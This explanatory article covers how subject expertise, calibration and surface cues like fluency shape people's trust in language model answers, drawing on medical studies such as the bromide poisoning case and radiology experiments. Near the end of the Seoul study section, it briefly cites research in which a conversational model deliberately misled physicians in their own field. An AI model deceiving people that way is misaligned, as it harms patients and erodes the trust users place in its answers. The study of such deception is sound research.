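# Expert judgement of AI output: how subject knowledge and taste shape trust in a model's answers

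## What it means to judge, trust and rely on an AI answer

In expert judgement of AI output, people with trained knowledge of a subject assess a language model's answers about it. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from very large amounts of writing to produce text in reply to a request. Psychologists, physicians and computer scientists study how experts and novices read these replies differently. A novice here is anyone without knowledge of the subject, however able or educated they are otherwise. An expert can compare an answer with what they already know, while a novice mostly has to judge it by how it reads. Either can accept a bad answer or reject a good one.

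One case, which doctors described in a medical journal in August 2025, shows a novice and an expert facing the same claim. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. According to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), he read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He had bought it online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital. He had studied nutrition at college, but he needed knowledge of toxicology. A physician explained the error in a newspaper column, The Mining Journal's *Urology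 pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025), writing that bromide can replace chloride in cleaning, for example, but not in food.

A person goes through four steps between reading such an answer and being helped or harmed by it. First, they notice features of the answer. The physician notices that a fact about cleaning has turned up in advice about eating, while another reader may notice only that the answer is clear and to the point. Readers often use features like length, polish or stated confidence as cues to quality. Second, they judge from what they noticed whether the answer is right. Third, that judgement affects how much they trust both this answer and the model generally. Fourth, they act, by ordering the sodium bromide, asking a pharmacist or dropping the idea. One step doesn't always determine the next. The columnist condemned the bromide advice but kept a general trust in ChatGPT,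 and still uses it extensively, including for difficult medical problems at work.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They treat reliance as a behaviour, drawing on a psychological model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. With a language model, trust is a person's belief that an answer, or the model in general, is right or good, and reliance is whether the person adopts, changes or rejects the answer.

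Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

The same review opens with failures of both kinds. Pilots let an autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into a crash without taking manual control, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, relying on a faulty navigation system, drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For AI answers, overreliance means adopting a wrong answer that the reader should have rejected. Accepting one wrong answer from a very good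 source is not necessarily poor judgement because, as Lee and See point out, relying on an imperfect system can be sensible even though it will sometimes turn out badly. Overreliance includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against evidence one has or could easily get. Underreliance means rejecting or discounting an answer that is right, or better than one's own.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both overreliance and underreliance in 223 dermatologists, most of whom they recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist classified 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI system's advice. The researchers controlled whether the advice was correct. In 1,384 decisions the dermatologist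 was wrong at first and the advice was right. The dermatologists switched in only 139 of these, so they under-relied on the AI about 90% of the time. In another 569 decisions the dermatologist was right at first and the advice was wrong. They kept their answer in 487 of these and over-relied in the rest, about 14%. Their accuracy rose by an average of 1% with the AI's help. Classifying images is quite different from reading prose, so these proportions may not carry over to chatbots, but they are a reason not to treat overreliance as the only danger.

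Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose a user feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers, and 70 of them are right. The user expects ten errors and gets thirty, so they overtrust the answers by 20 percentage points. A user who felt only 50% sure of the same answers would undertrust them by the same amount.

The gap between the believed and actual error rates matters when the user decides whether to check an answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, and a check that would reliably catch the error costs $20. A user who believes that 10% of answers are wrong expects to lose 0.10 × $100 = $10 by not checking, so they skip the check. If 30% are actually wrong, the expected loss is 0.30 × $100 = $30, and the check is worth paying for.

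Those sums also show that high trust alone is no reason to stop checking. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) studies how language models rely on imperfect partners, and counts reliance as calibrated when it minimises total expected cost. A reliable source may still need checking if an error would be severe, and checking an unreliable one achieves little if the result could not change the decision. In one of the study's scenarios, a trial of a junior source cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models tested chose the trial. The man with the sodium bromide was in the opposite situation, since asking a pharmacist would have taken him a few minutes and the error put him in hospital.

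A user can be well calibrated on average without knowing which answers are wrong. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a user who is 70% sure of each one is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 30 are wrong. Another user might sort the same answers into 60 that look sound, of which 57 are right, and 40 that look doubtful, of which 13 are right. By checking only the 40, this user would find 27 of the 30 errors. Lee and See describe a closely related property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes can improve a reader's calibration, but it doesn't help them sort right answers from wrong ones. That takes knowledge of the subject or some other way to tell the answers apart.

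### What expertise consists of

Part of expertise is how a person's knowledge is organised. Collins, in *Expertise*, a course text on decision making, describes expertise as deep and highly organised knowledge of a field, with rich mental models and more effective strategies. A toxicologist connects the fact that bromide resembles chloride with what each substance does in the body, so a claim about diet that relies on the resemblance also brings the objection to mind.

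Expert judgement also depends on recognising patterns quickly. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which takes strong players about a decade to learn. They also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. By asking them about particular incidents, researchers identified the cues they had used, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

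Experts also know where errors tend to occur, which helps them judge AI answers. An answer about newborns that listed the adult signs of infection would read well, but a neonatal nurse would know to check that list. Kahneman and Klein treat the ability to recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise.

The two psychologists had come to the subject from opposing camps. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single plan and usually needed no other. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. Earlier, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he had felt sure he could predict how each would do, but the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had negligible value. Klein and Kahneman expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an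 expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a similar consensus since the 1990s, that such expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

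A burning building gives early signs that it will collapse, so a fire commander can learn them. A share's price already reflects the public information about it, so a trader has little to learn from. Long-term political forecasters also have little to learn from, and in Philip Tetlock's study, highly educated and experienced experts did not beat untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested the hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made him seem right.

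Feeling sure is a poor substitute for either condition. Kahneman and Klein conclude that correct intuitions don't feel different from wrong ones, and that a person's confidence often reflects how consistent the information is, regardless of its quality. Professionals are also good at some parts of their work and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, an auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

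Judging a model's answers meets these conditions only in part. A cardiologist may have learned about the heart in a fairly regular field with decent feedback, but judging what a chatbot writes about the heart is a newer task, and a reader who accepts a plausible error may never find out. The regularities also shift as companies replace their models. When Illingworth put the bromide question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, so an expert who had learned to watch for that error would have been looking for the wrong thing. Many professionals probably have fractionated expertise, strong on the subject and weaker on the ways models go wrong. This is an extension of Kahneman and Klein's argument, which predates such systems, and not one of their findings.

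Taste is the trained ability to tell better work from worse where no fixed test of correctness exists. Two summaries of a clinical trial can both be accurate, for example, and an experienced editor will still prefer one, often within a few lines. Like expertise, taste depends on long exposure and quick recognition, but the feedback comes mainly from other people's opinions. Researchers in Klein's tradition face a milder form of this problem, because they usually let colleagues decide who counts as an expert. They also ask for evidence that the consensus reflects objective success, but such evidence is much harder to find for prose.

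### Subject expertise and skill with AI

Skill in using AI is separate from subject knowledge. It includes phrasing a request well, supplying the context a model needs, and knowing which kinds of task models tend to fail at. A programmer who uses chatbots all day may know little about salt, and a toxicologist may never have used a chatbot. After the bromide case, the columnist advised putting questions in the right context and applying knowledge and common sense to the reply, which requires both abilities.

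Studies that don't separate subject knowledge from familiarity with technology can mislead, because the two may affect reliance in opposite ways. Küper and colleagues measured them separately, assessing technology expertise by how much people like engaging with technology and how far they feel in control of it. People with more medical experience relied less on the AI's advice. By contrast, Lee and See describe an experiment in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. The task was artificial and had no direct connection to real systems, so familiarity with automation is a more plausible explanation than knowledge of flying. Neither result shows who relied on the advice appropriately, since relying less is an improvement only when the advice is bad.

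### Why fluent answers make the problem harder

Before language models, a well-written page on a technical subject was weak evidence that its author understood the subject. Advertisers and quacks can write well too, but writing several coherent paragraphs about electrolytes, with the terms in the right places, took effort, and people who made that effort had usually learned something along the way. A language model produces such paragraphs with almost no effort from the user, whether the answer is right or wrong.

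A cue such as good prose is useful to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of right answers used to read well and only 30% of wrong ones did. Good prose then tripled the odds that an answer was right. If 70% of answers are right overall, it raised those odds from 7:3 to 7:1, or a probability of about 88%. If right and wrong answers come to read equally well, the odds stay at 7:3. A reader who still trusts good prose as much as before will be nearly 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, like the miscalibrated user in the earlier example.

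Surface cues influenced people's trust long before chatbots. Lee and See review studies in which trust depended on features with no obvious link to what a system could do. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of the author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures.

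In a recent case, the Guardian asked charities and medical experts to review AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Search Engine Journal reported that Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous. Doctors tell many people to eat less fat, so a patient would have had little reason to question it. Google disputed the reporting, saying that many examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its overviews are factual and helpful. That may well be true, but it would not help this patient much, because a good general record makes people less likely to suspect the remaining errors.

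AI's track record also varies with the question and the system. In *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, Houston (2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". Warnings could at least make novices less trusting in general, but in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory found that Google showed none when users first saw its medical advice.

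Newer models may also make errors that are harder to see. Illingworth complained that the October 2026 answers left things out. A careful novice might look up a false statement, but a reader can't notice an omission without already knowing what a full answer would contain.

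## How subject knowledge exposes errors

Before reading a model's answer, an expert usually has some idea of what a full and correct one would contain. The expert compares the answer with that expectation, inspects the weak points of the rationale (the model's explanation for its answer), and then decides whether to look further. A novice can follow the same steps, but each one works less well without knowledge of the subject.

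### The steps of a check

One patient's case illustrates these steps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, diagnose a 59-year-old woman from a short description. Her right eye had been blind for several years and had been painful and inflamed for four days. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormally dense bone in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue for a diagnosis. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented middle layer of the eye.

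A radiologist reading this description might think of melanoma before seeing any answer, since melanoma of the eye often spreads to the liver. Or the radiologist might have only a short list of diseases that would fit and a sense of what would be odd. A novice mostly expects the answer to have the right form, which means naming a disease, mentioning the symptoms and sounding medical. Almost anything a language model writes will meet that standard, so the novice has little to test the answer against.

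An expert next compares the model's answer with the one they expected. When Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible diagnoses, its five suggestions began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. To a novice, both are cancers that can spread, so either seems to fit. A radiologist would see that the two start in different kinds of cell, and that GPT-4's first suggestion would mean the mass in the eye had spread from elsewhere. A mismatch doesn't settle which answer is right, because the expert may be mistaken, and an expert who shares the model's mistake won't find a mismatch.

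A rationale helps because it breaks an answer into smaller claims that the reader can check one at a time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its diagnosis step by step, it correctly identified melanoma of the eye. One of its supporting points, headed "Pathological Confirmation", cited the removal of the eye. But the description contains no laboratory result, and the surgeons had removed the eye partly to get one.

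An attentive novice could catch that slip by rereading the description. They would have much more trouble checking GPT-4's general claims about disease. For example, it ranked lymphoma below carcinoma on the grounds that lymphoma in the eye socket would not typically involve the liver and spine so widely. A novice also can't easily tell how much a flaw matters. The missing laboratory result matters little here, since the long blindness and the masses in the liver point to melanoma without it. An expert knows which claims the conclusion depends on and can concentrate on those.

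The last step is deciding whether to look further. The radiologist knows that the laboratory report on the eye would probably settle the question, so checking may take one phone call. An uneasy novice has no specific question to ask. They may look up metastatic carcinoma and find that it exists and often spreads to the liver, which is true but doesn't help. They also have to guess how likely an error is, and so whether a check is worth the effort.

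### Discernment and suspicion

A reader who rejects many wrong answers may know the subject well, or may just reject a lot of answers, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks like spotting aircraft on radar, gives a way to distinguish the two cases.

In the theory, each answer looks wrong to the reader to some degree. That degree varies among right answers and among wrong ones, forming two overlapping bell curves, which have equal width in the simplest version. The curve for wrong answers is centred higher because they look more wrong on average. The reader rejects every answer that looks more wrong than some threshold. Subject knowledge moves the curves further apart. Suspicion lowers the threshold, so the reader rejects more answers, both right and wrong.

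A hit here means rejecting a wrong answer, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. If H is the share of wrong answers that a reader rejects, and F is the share of right answers that they reject, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The distance between the two curves, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discernment. It is 0 for a reader who rejects right and wrong answers equally often. The position of the threshold is c, which is positive for a reader who leans towards accepting answers and negative for one who leans towards rejecting them.

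A hypothetical expert rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The table compares this expert with two hypothetical novices when each reads 100 answers, 70 of which are right.

| Reader | H | F | d′ | c | Wrong answers adopted, of 30 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
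| Expert | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 6 | 7 |
| Trusting novice | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 21 | 14 |
| Suspicious novice | 60% | 48% | 0.30 | −0.10 | 12 | 34 |

The suspicious novice and the trusting one have almost the same d′, meaning they are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The suspicious novice catches twice as many errors because they reject more answers overall, including nearly half of the right ones. In an experiment that used only wrong answers, the suspicious novice would look twice as good at spotting errors.

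Both novices are so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones that a blanket rule beats their judgement, although which rule is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the trusting novice makes 35 mistakes and the suspicious novice 46, while someone who accepted everything would make only 30. If adopting a wrong answer costs $100 and rejecting a right one costs $20, the trusting novice loses $2,380 and the suspicious novice $1,880, while someone who rejected everything would lose only $1,400. The expert does better than either rule, with 13 mistakes in the first case and a loss of $740 in the second.

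Experts judge some parts of their field better than others, so a reader's d′ (their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones) also depends on which answers they read. A pharmacist might have a high d′ for dosage errors but a d′ near zero for errors that come from an outdated guideline they still believe.

### The Seoul radiology study

In August 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study from Seoul National University Hospital on when readers of chest images accept a model's wrong suggestions. Ten readers evaluated 100 cases involving X-ray, CT, MRI or PET images, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the cases came from a weekly teaching series of the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, and that each case's author had set the correct diagnosis. Readers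 first answered multiple-choice questions about the cases alone. In a second session they also saw a model's suggestion and rationale.

The researchers deliberately used a good set-up and a bad one, and assigned them at random. In the good one, GPT-5 received clinical data and a radiologist's written description of the images, and 76% of its diagnoses were right. In the bad one, the older GPT-4o received the same clinical data with the images themselves instead of a description, and only 27% were right. This gave the readers plenty of wrong suggestions to catch. Because the set-ups differed in both the model and the input, the gap in accuracy can't be attributed to either alone.

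The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which some factor multiplies those odds, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Better rationales had an odds ratio of 1.71 for accepting a wrong suggestion, and greater expertise had one of 0.54. To see what this means, suppose that a reader accepts 40% of wrong suggestions, which is odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 1.14, or an acceptance rate of 53%. Multiplying the original odds by 0.54 gives 0.36, or 26%. (The 40% is invented.)

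Better rationales also made readers less likely to reject right suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.79. Readers therefore became more accepting in general, which in signal detection terms is a shift in threshold. Taken at face value, the two odds ratios also imply a small loss of discernment, because better rationales reduced the odds of rejecting wrong suggestions more than the odds of rejecting right ones. If they affected the invented expert in the table in the same way, hits would fall from 80% to 70% and false alarms from 10% to 8%. The expert's d′ would drop from 2.1 to 1.9, and c would rise from 0.22 to 0.44.

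AuntMinnie describes the case of a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall, which was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. The model's rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura into the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. A solitary fibrous tumour can look like that too, so the description gave little reason to prefer one diagnosis over the other. The rationale didn't describe what a solitary fibrous tumour looks like, so a reader had to know that already to notice the problem.

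The other patient, a 61-year-old man with diabetes and a cough, had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers had chosen the wrong diagnosis without the model's help. The model suggested mucormycosis with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5, and all five readers then chose correctly. Distrusting persuasive rationales would have prevented the mistake about the tumour, but it might have led readers to reject the correct diagnosis here.

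Experts accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and the study has some evidence that this wasn't merely because they rejected more suggestions of every kind. Expertise had an odds ratio of 2.06 for what the researchers called adequate interaction, roughly accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. About half the suggestions across the two set-ups were right, so a reader who was only more suspicious would have lost much of the gain from rejecting wrong suggestions by rejecting right ones too. The model's confidence had a larger odds ratio, 3.82, but its effect was weaker among experts, presumably because they had more else to go on. Readers' own confidence also gave some protection against wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80), though less than expertise did.

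The study had only ten readers, and teaching cases tend to be harder and stranger than a hospital's daily work. The researchers also could not assign expertise at random, so the more expert readers may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made. The protection that expertise gives is also limited. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from clinical experience when a model deliberately misled physicians in their own field, and an experiment with mammograms found automation bias among experienced readers as well.

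### Explanations as material for checking

If better rationales make wrong suggestions more persuasive, readers might be safer with no rationale at all. Spitzer and colleagues tested this more directly in the experiment that included the woman with melanoma. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each 20 cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from options, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

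The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. Where it gives a range, the rate varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. The rates for the list refer to its first diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | Followed wrong diagnoses | Followed right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% | 81–90% |
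| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% | 91–94% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that this format helped the radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, because they could test its reasoning against what they knew. There is strong evidence that it helped more than the list did. If every departure from GPT-4's diagnosis counts as a rejection, the radiologists' d′ was between 1.8 and 2.1 with step-by-step reasoning and never above 0.8 with the list. Both formats ran to about 200 words, so length doesn't explain the difference.

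The comparison with the plain diagnosis is much less clear. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would raise the radiologists' scores even if they judged no better. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the plain diagnosis in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers analysed only the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. That second analysis left out many of the cases where the AI's help could have made a difference.

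The rates for wrong diagnoses also come from few cases. GPT-4 was 80% accurate on 20 cases in the step-by-step format, so it made only four mistakes, and not all of them were on the cases it got wrong in the other formats. The rates also count radiologists as having followed GPT-4 when they would have given the same diagnosis anyway. The experiment's best-supported findings are that the list was a poor aid for catching errors and that the step-by-step reasoning did no such damage.

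Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did so badly because five diagnoses look complete, so readers stop considering anything else, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. They point to older research by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes, which found that people tended not to notice missing branches. In the woman's case, a radiologist choosing among GPT-4's five suggestions would never have reached melanoma, because it wasn't one of them. A reader who finds a flaw in a single diagnosis and its reasoning is free to think of any alternative. The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so they would not have known from their own impressions which one to avoid.

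An explanation can also shorten the time an expert spends checking an AI's answer. RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* describes a 2024 study in which physicians spent less time considering the AI's advice, and agreed with it more often, when it came with a local explanation, which points to a particular part of the X-ray. Pointing to the spot makes the claim easier to verify, but it may also make physicians feel that the X-ray has already been checked.

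It may also matter whether readers form their own diagnosis before or after seeing the model's answer. RT Medical recommends that they record theirs first, so that the answer doesn't influence the expectation they check it against. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they came afterwards. The recommendation and the research are compatible, because a reader who has already committed to a diagnosis is probably harder both to mislead and to help. The best order would therefore depend on how often the model is right compared with the reader. Neither the Seoul study nor the American one compared the two orders.

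### How the two studies fit together

In the Seoul study, more expert readers accepted considerably fewer wrong suggestions. In the American experiment, Spitzer and colleagues found that the effects of the formats were largely consistent across radiologists' levels of experience. These findings are compatible, because more and less experienced radiologists could gain equally from step-by-step reasoning even if the more experienced ones accepted fewer errors in every format.

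The American participants also varied less in knowledge. Spitzer and colleagues divided them at 12 years of experience in radiology, so even the less experienced half were working radiologists. Standard textbook knowledge was enough for 80% of the cases. RT Medical reports that the relevant expertise in Seoul was in the type of imaging at hand. Years of practice are only a rough proxy for that, since a radiologist with 20 years of reading brain scans may know less about tumours of the pleura than a chest specialist with five.

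Chance may also have hidden a difference. Only 23 radiologists saw the step-by-step reasoning, and dividing them by experience leaves about a dozen in each group. With groups that small, a very large difference would show up, but a moderate one could easily go undetected.

Most likely, step-by-step reasoning helps anyone who knows enough to test the steps, and more specialised knowledge lets a reader test more of them. On cases within their own subspecialty, specialists who saw the reasoning still scored about 13 percentage points higher than those without AI. For a reader who can't test the steps, the same text may work mainly as persuasion, as the better rationales seem to have done in Seoul. The American experiment couldn't test this, because everyone in it was a radiologist.

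### What partial knowledge adds

Less expert users often gain more from a model than experts do, which seems odd if experts are better at judging its output. One study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* compared five chest radiologists with five residents, doctors still in training, on 93 cases. According to Omnicuris' *LLM-augmented diagnostic reasoning in thoracic imaging*, the residents' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, while the radiologists' accuracy didn't change significantly. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* similarly reports that physicians in internal and emergency medicine improved significantly with annotated advice on chest X-rays, while radiologists improved only slightly.

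Larger gains don't require better judgement. A reader who is right half the time and copies a model that is right 65% of the time gains 15 percentage points without judging any of its answers. A better test is whether the reader and the model together do better than the model alone. The residents narrowly passed this test. Gemini was right 60.4% of the time when it worked from their written descriptions of the images, and the residents reached 65.2% with its help. They must have rejected some of its mistakes and kept right answers of their own. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports the same pattern in a randomised trial, where students with a model did better than both students alone and the model alone.

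The radiologists in the American experiment failed this test, since GPT-4 on its own scored higher than every group. Part of the reason is that after rejecting a wrong diagnosis they still had to find the right one, which is evidently harder. The step-by-step group rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, which gave them a chance to improve on it in about 14% of all cases. They also replaced between 6% and 9% of its right diagnoses with wrong ones, which lowered their score by 5 to 7 percentage points. Since GPT-4 still scored higher, they must have found the correct diagnosis for at most about half of the errors they rejected.

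Expertise also improves the answer itself, because experts give the model better descriptions. In the chest study, Gemini was right 67.3% of the time with the radiologists' descriptions, about seven percentage points more than with the residents'. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports a similar advantage for experienced readers of brain scans. An expert knows which features of an image are worth mentioning. A resident who overlooks a feature leaves it out of the description, and will probably not notice that the answer fails to account for it.

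Even the students and residents in these studies had enough medical training to follow the terms in a rationale and to know some plausible alternatives to the model's suggested diagnosis. A patient reading the same rationale at home usually has neither advantage.

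## What readers go by when they cannot check an answer

Many people who ask chatbots about their health have no medical training to check the answers against. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor. People without medical training have to judge an answer partly by how easily it reads, how long it is, how confident it sounds, whether it agrees with them and whether it cites sources.

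### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in, such as the letters on a page or an argument. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz asked people whether factual statements were true. Some statements were in black on a white background, and others were in yellow, which is harder to read. Participants judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict and the black ones more often, regardless of whether they were true.

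One explanation is that people treat the feeling of ease as information. In a review, Schwarz et al. (2020) argue that people use such feelings, as well as what a text says, to judge truth, trust, risk and beauty. This is often sensible, because a statement is easier to read if the reader has seen it before, and familiar statements are probably true more often than unfamiliar ones. But readers can't easily tell whether a statement is easy to read because it is familiar or because it is clearly printed.

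Pleasure may also influence readers' judgements. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes a theory in which unexpectedly easy reading produces a slight, brief pleasure that people use in intuitive judgements. In one experiment, researchers recorded the activity of people's facial muscles as they read groups of three words. When the words belonged together, the smiling muscle became more active and the frowning muscle relaxed.

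*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) uses the same idea to explain beauty. It proposes that people like an object more when they can process it more easily, which would account for the appeal of symmetry, strong contrast and repetition. If this is right, a clear and orderly answer could seem both better written and more likely to be true because it is easy to process. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* revises the theory so that the effect also depends on what people expect and what they are trying to find out. Someone who expects every chatbot answer to read smoothly may be less impressed when one does.

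One study suggests that ease also matters when people judge medical advice. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a website, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them as well. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 44% as low in accuracy. Then 96 members of the public each read ten questions with an answer, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. The table gives their average ratings out of 5 and the share of answers they judged valid.

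| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well they understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored at least as well as the doctors' on every measure, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. The three kinds of answer didn't differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula. The formula measures word and sentence length, so it would miss the typing errors and broken sentences in some of the doctors' hurried replies, which readers probably noticed. The study didn't test whether easier reading caused the higher trust, but the results fit that explanation.

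The participants could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. They judged 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If those judgements count as rejections, d′ (their ability to tell the two apart) was about 0.5. Their threshold for rejecting an answer, c, was about 1.4, which means they accepted almost everything.

The result is also less damning than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing their source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. GPT-3 is also long out of date, and newer models make fewer mistakes and write better.

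### Length and confident wording

The probabilities a language model computes are often a better guide to whether its answer is right than the text the reader sees. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, but users normally don't see these numbers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of 301 Americans, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

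With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who is guessing. It was about 59% to 60% for the participants' ratings and 75% to 78% for the models' own probabilities. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, these figures give a d′ of about 0.3 for the participants, the same as for the two hypothetical novices, and about 1 for the models.

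Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not clearly better at this, but self-ratings are a weak measure of expertise. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Everyday questions are usually easier, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much people overestimate a model.

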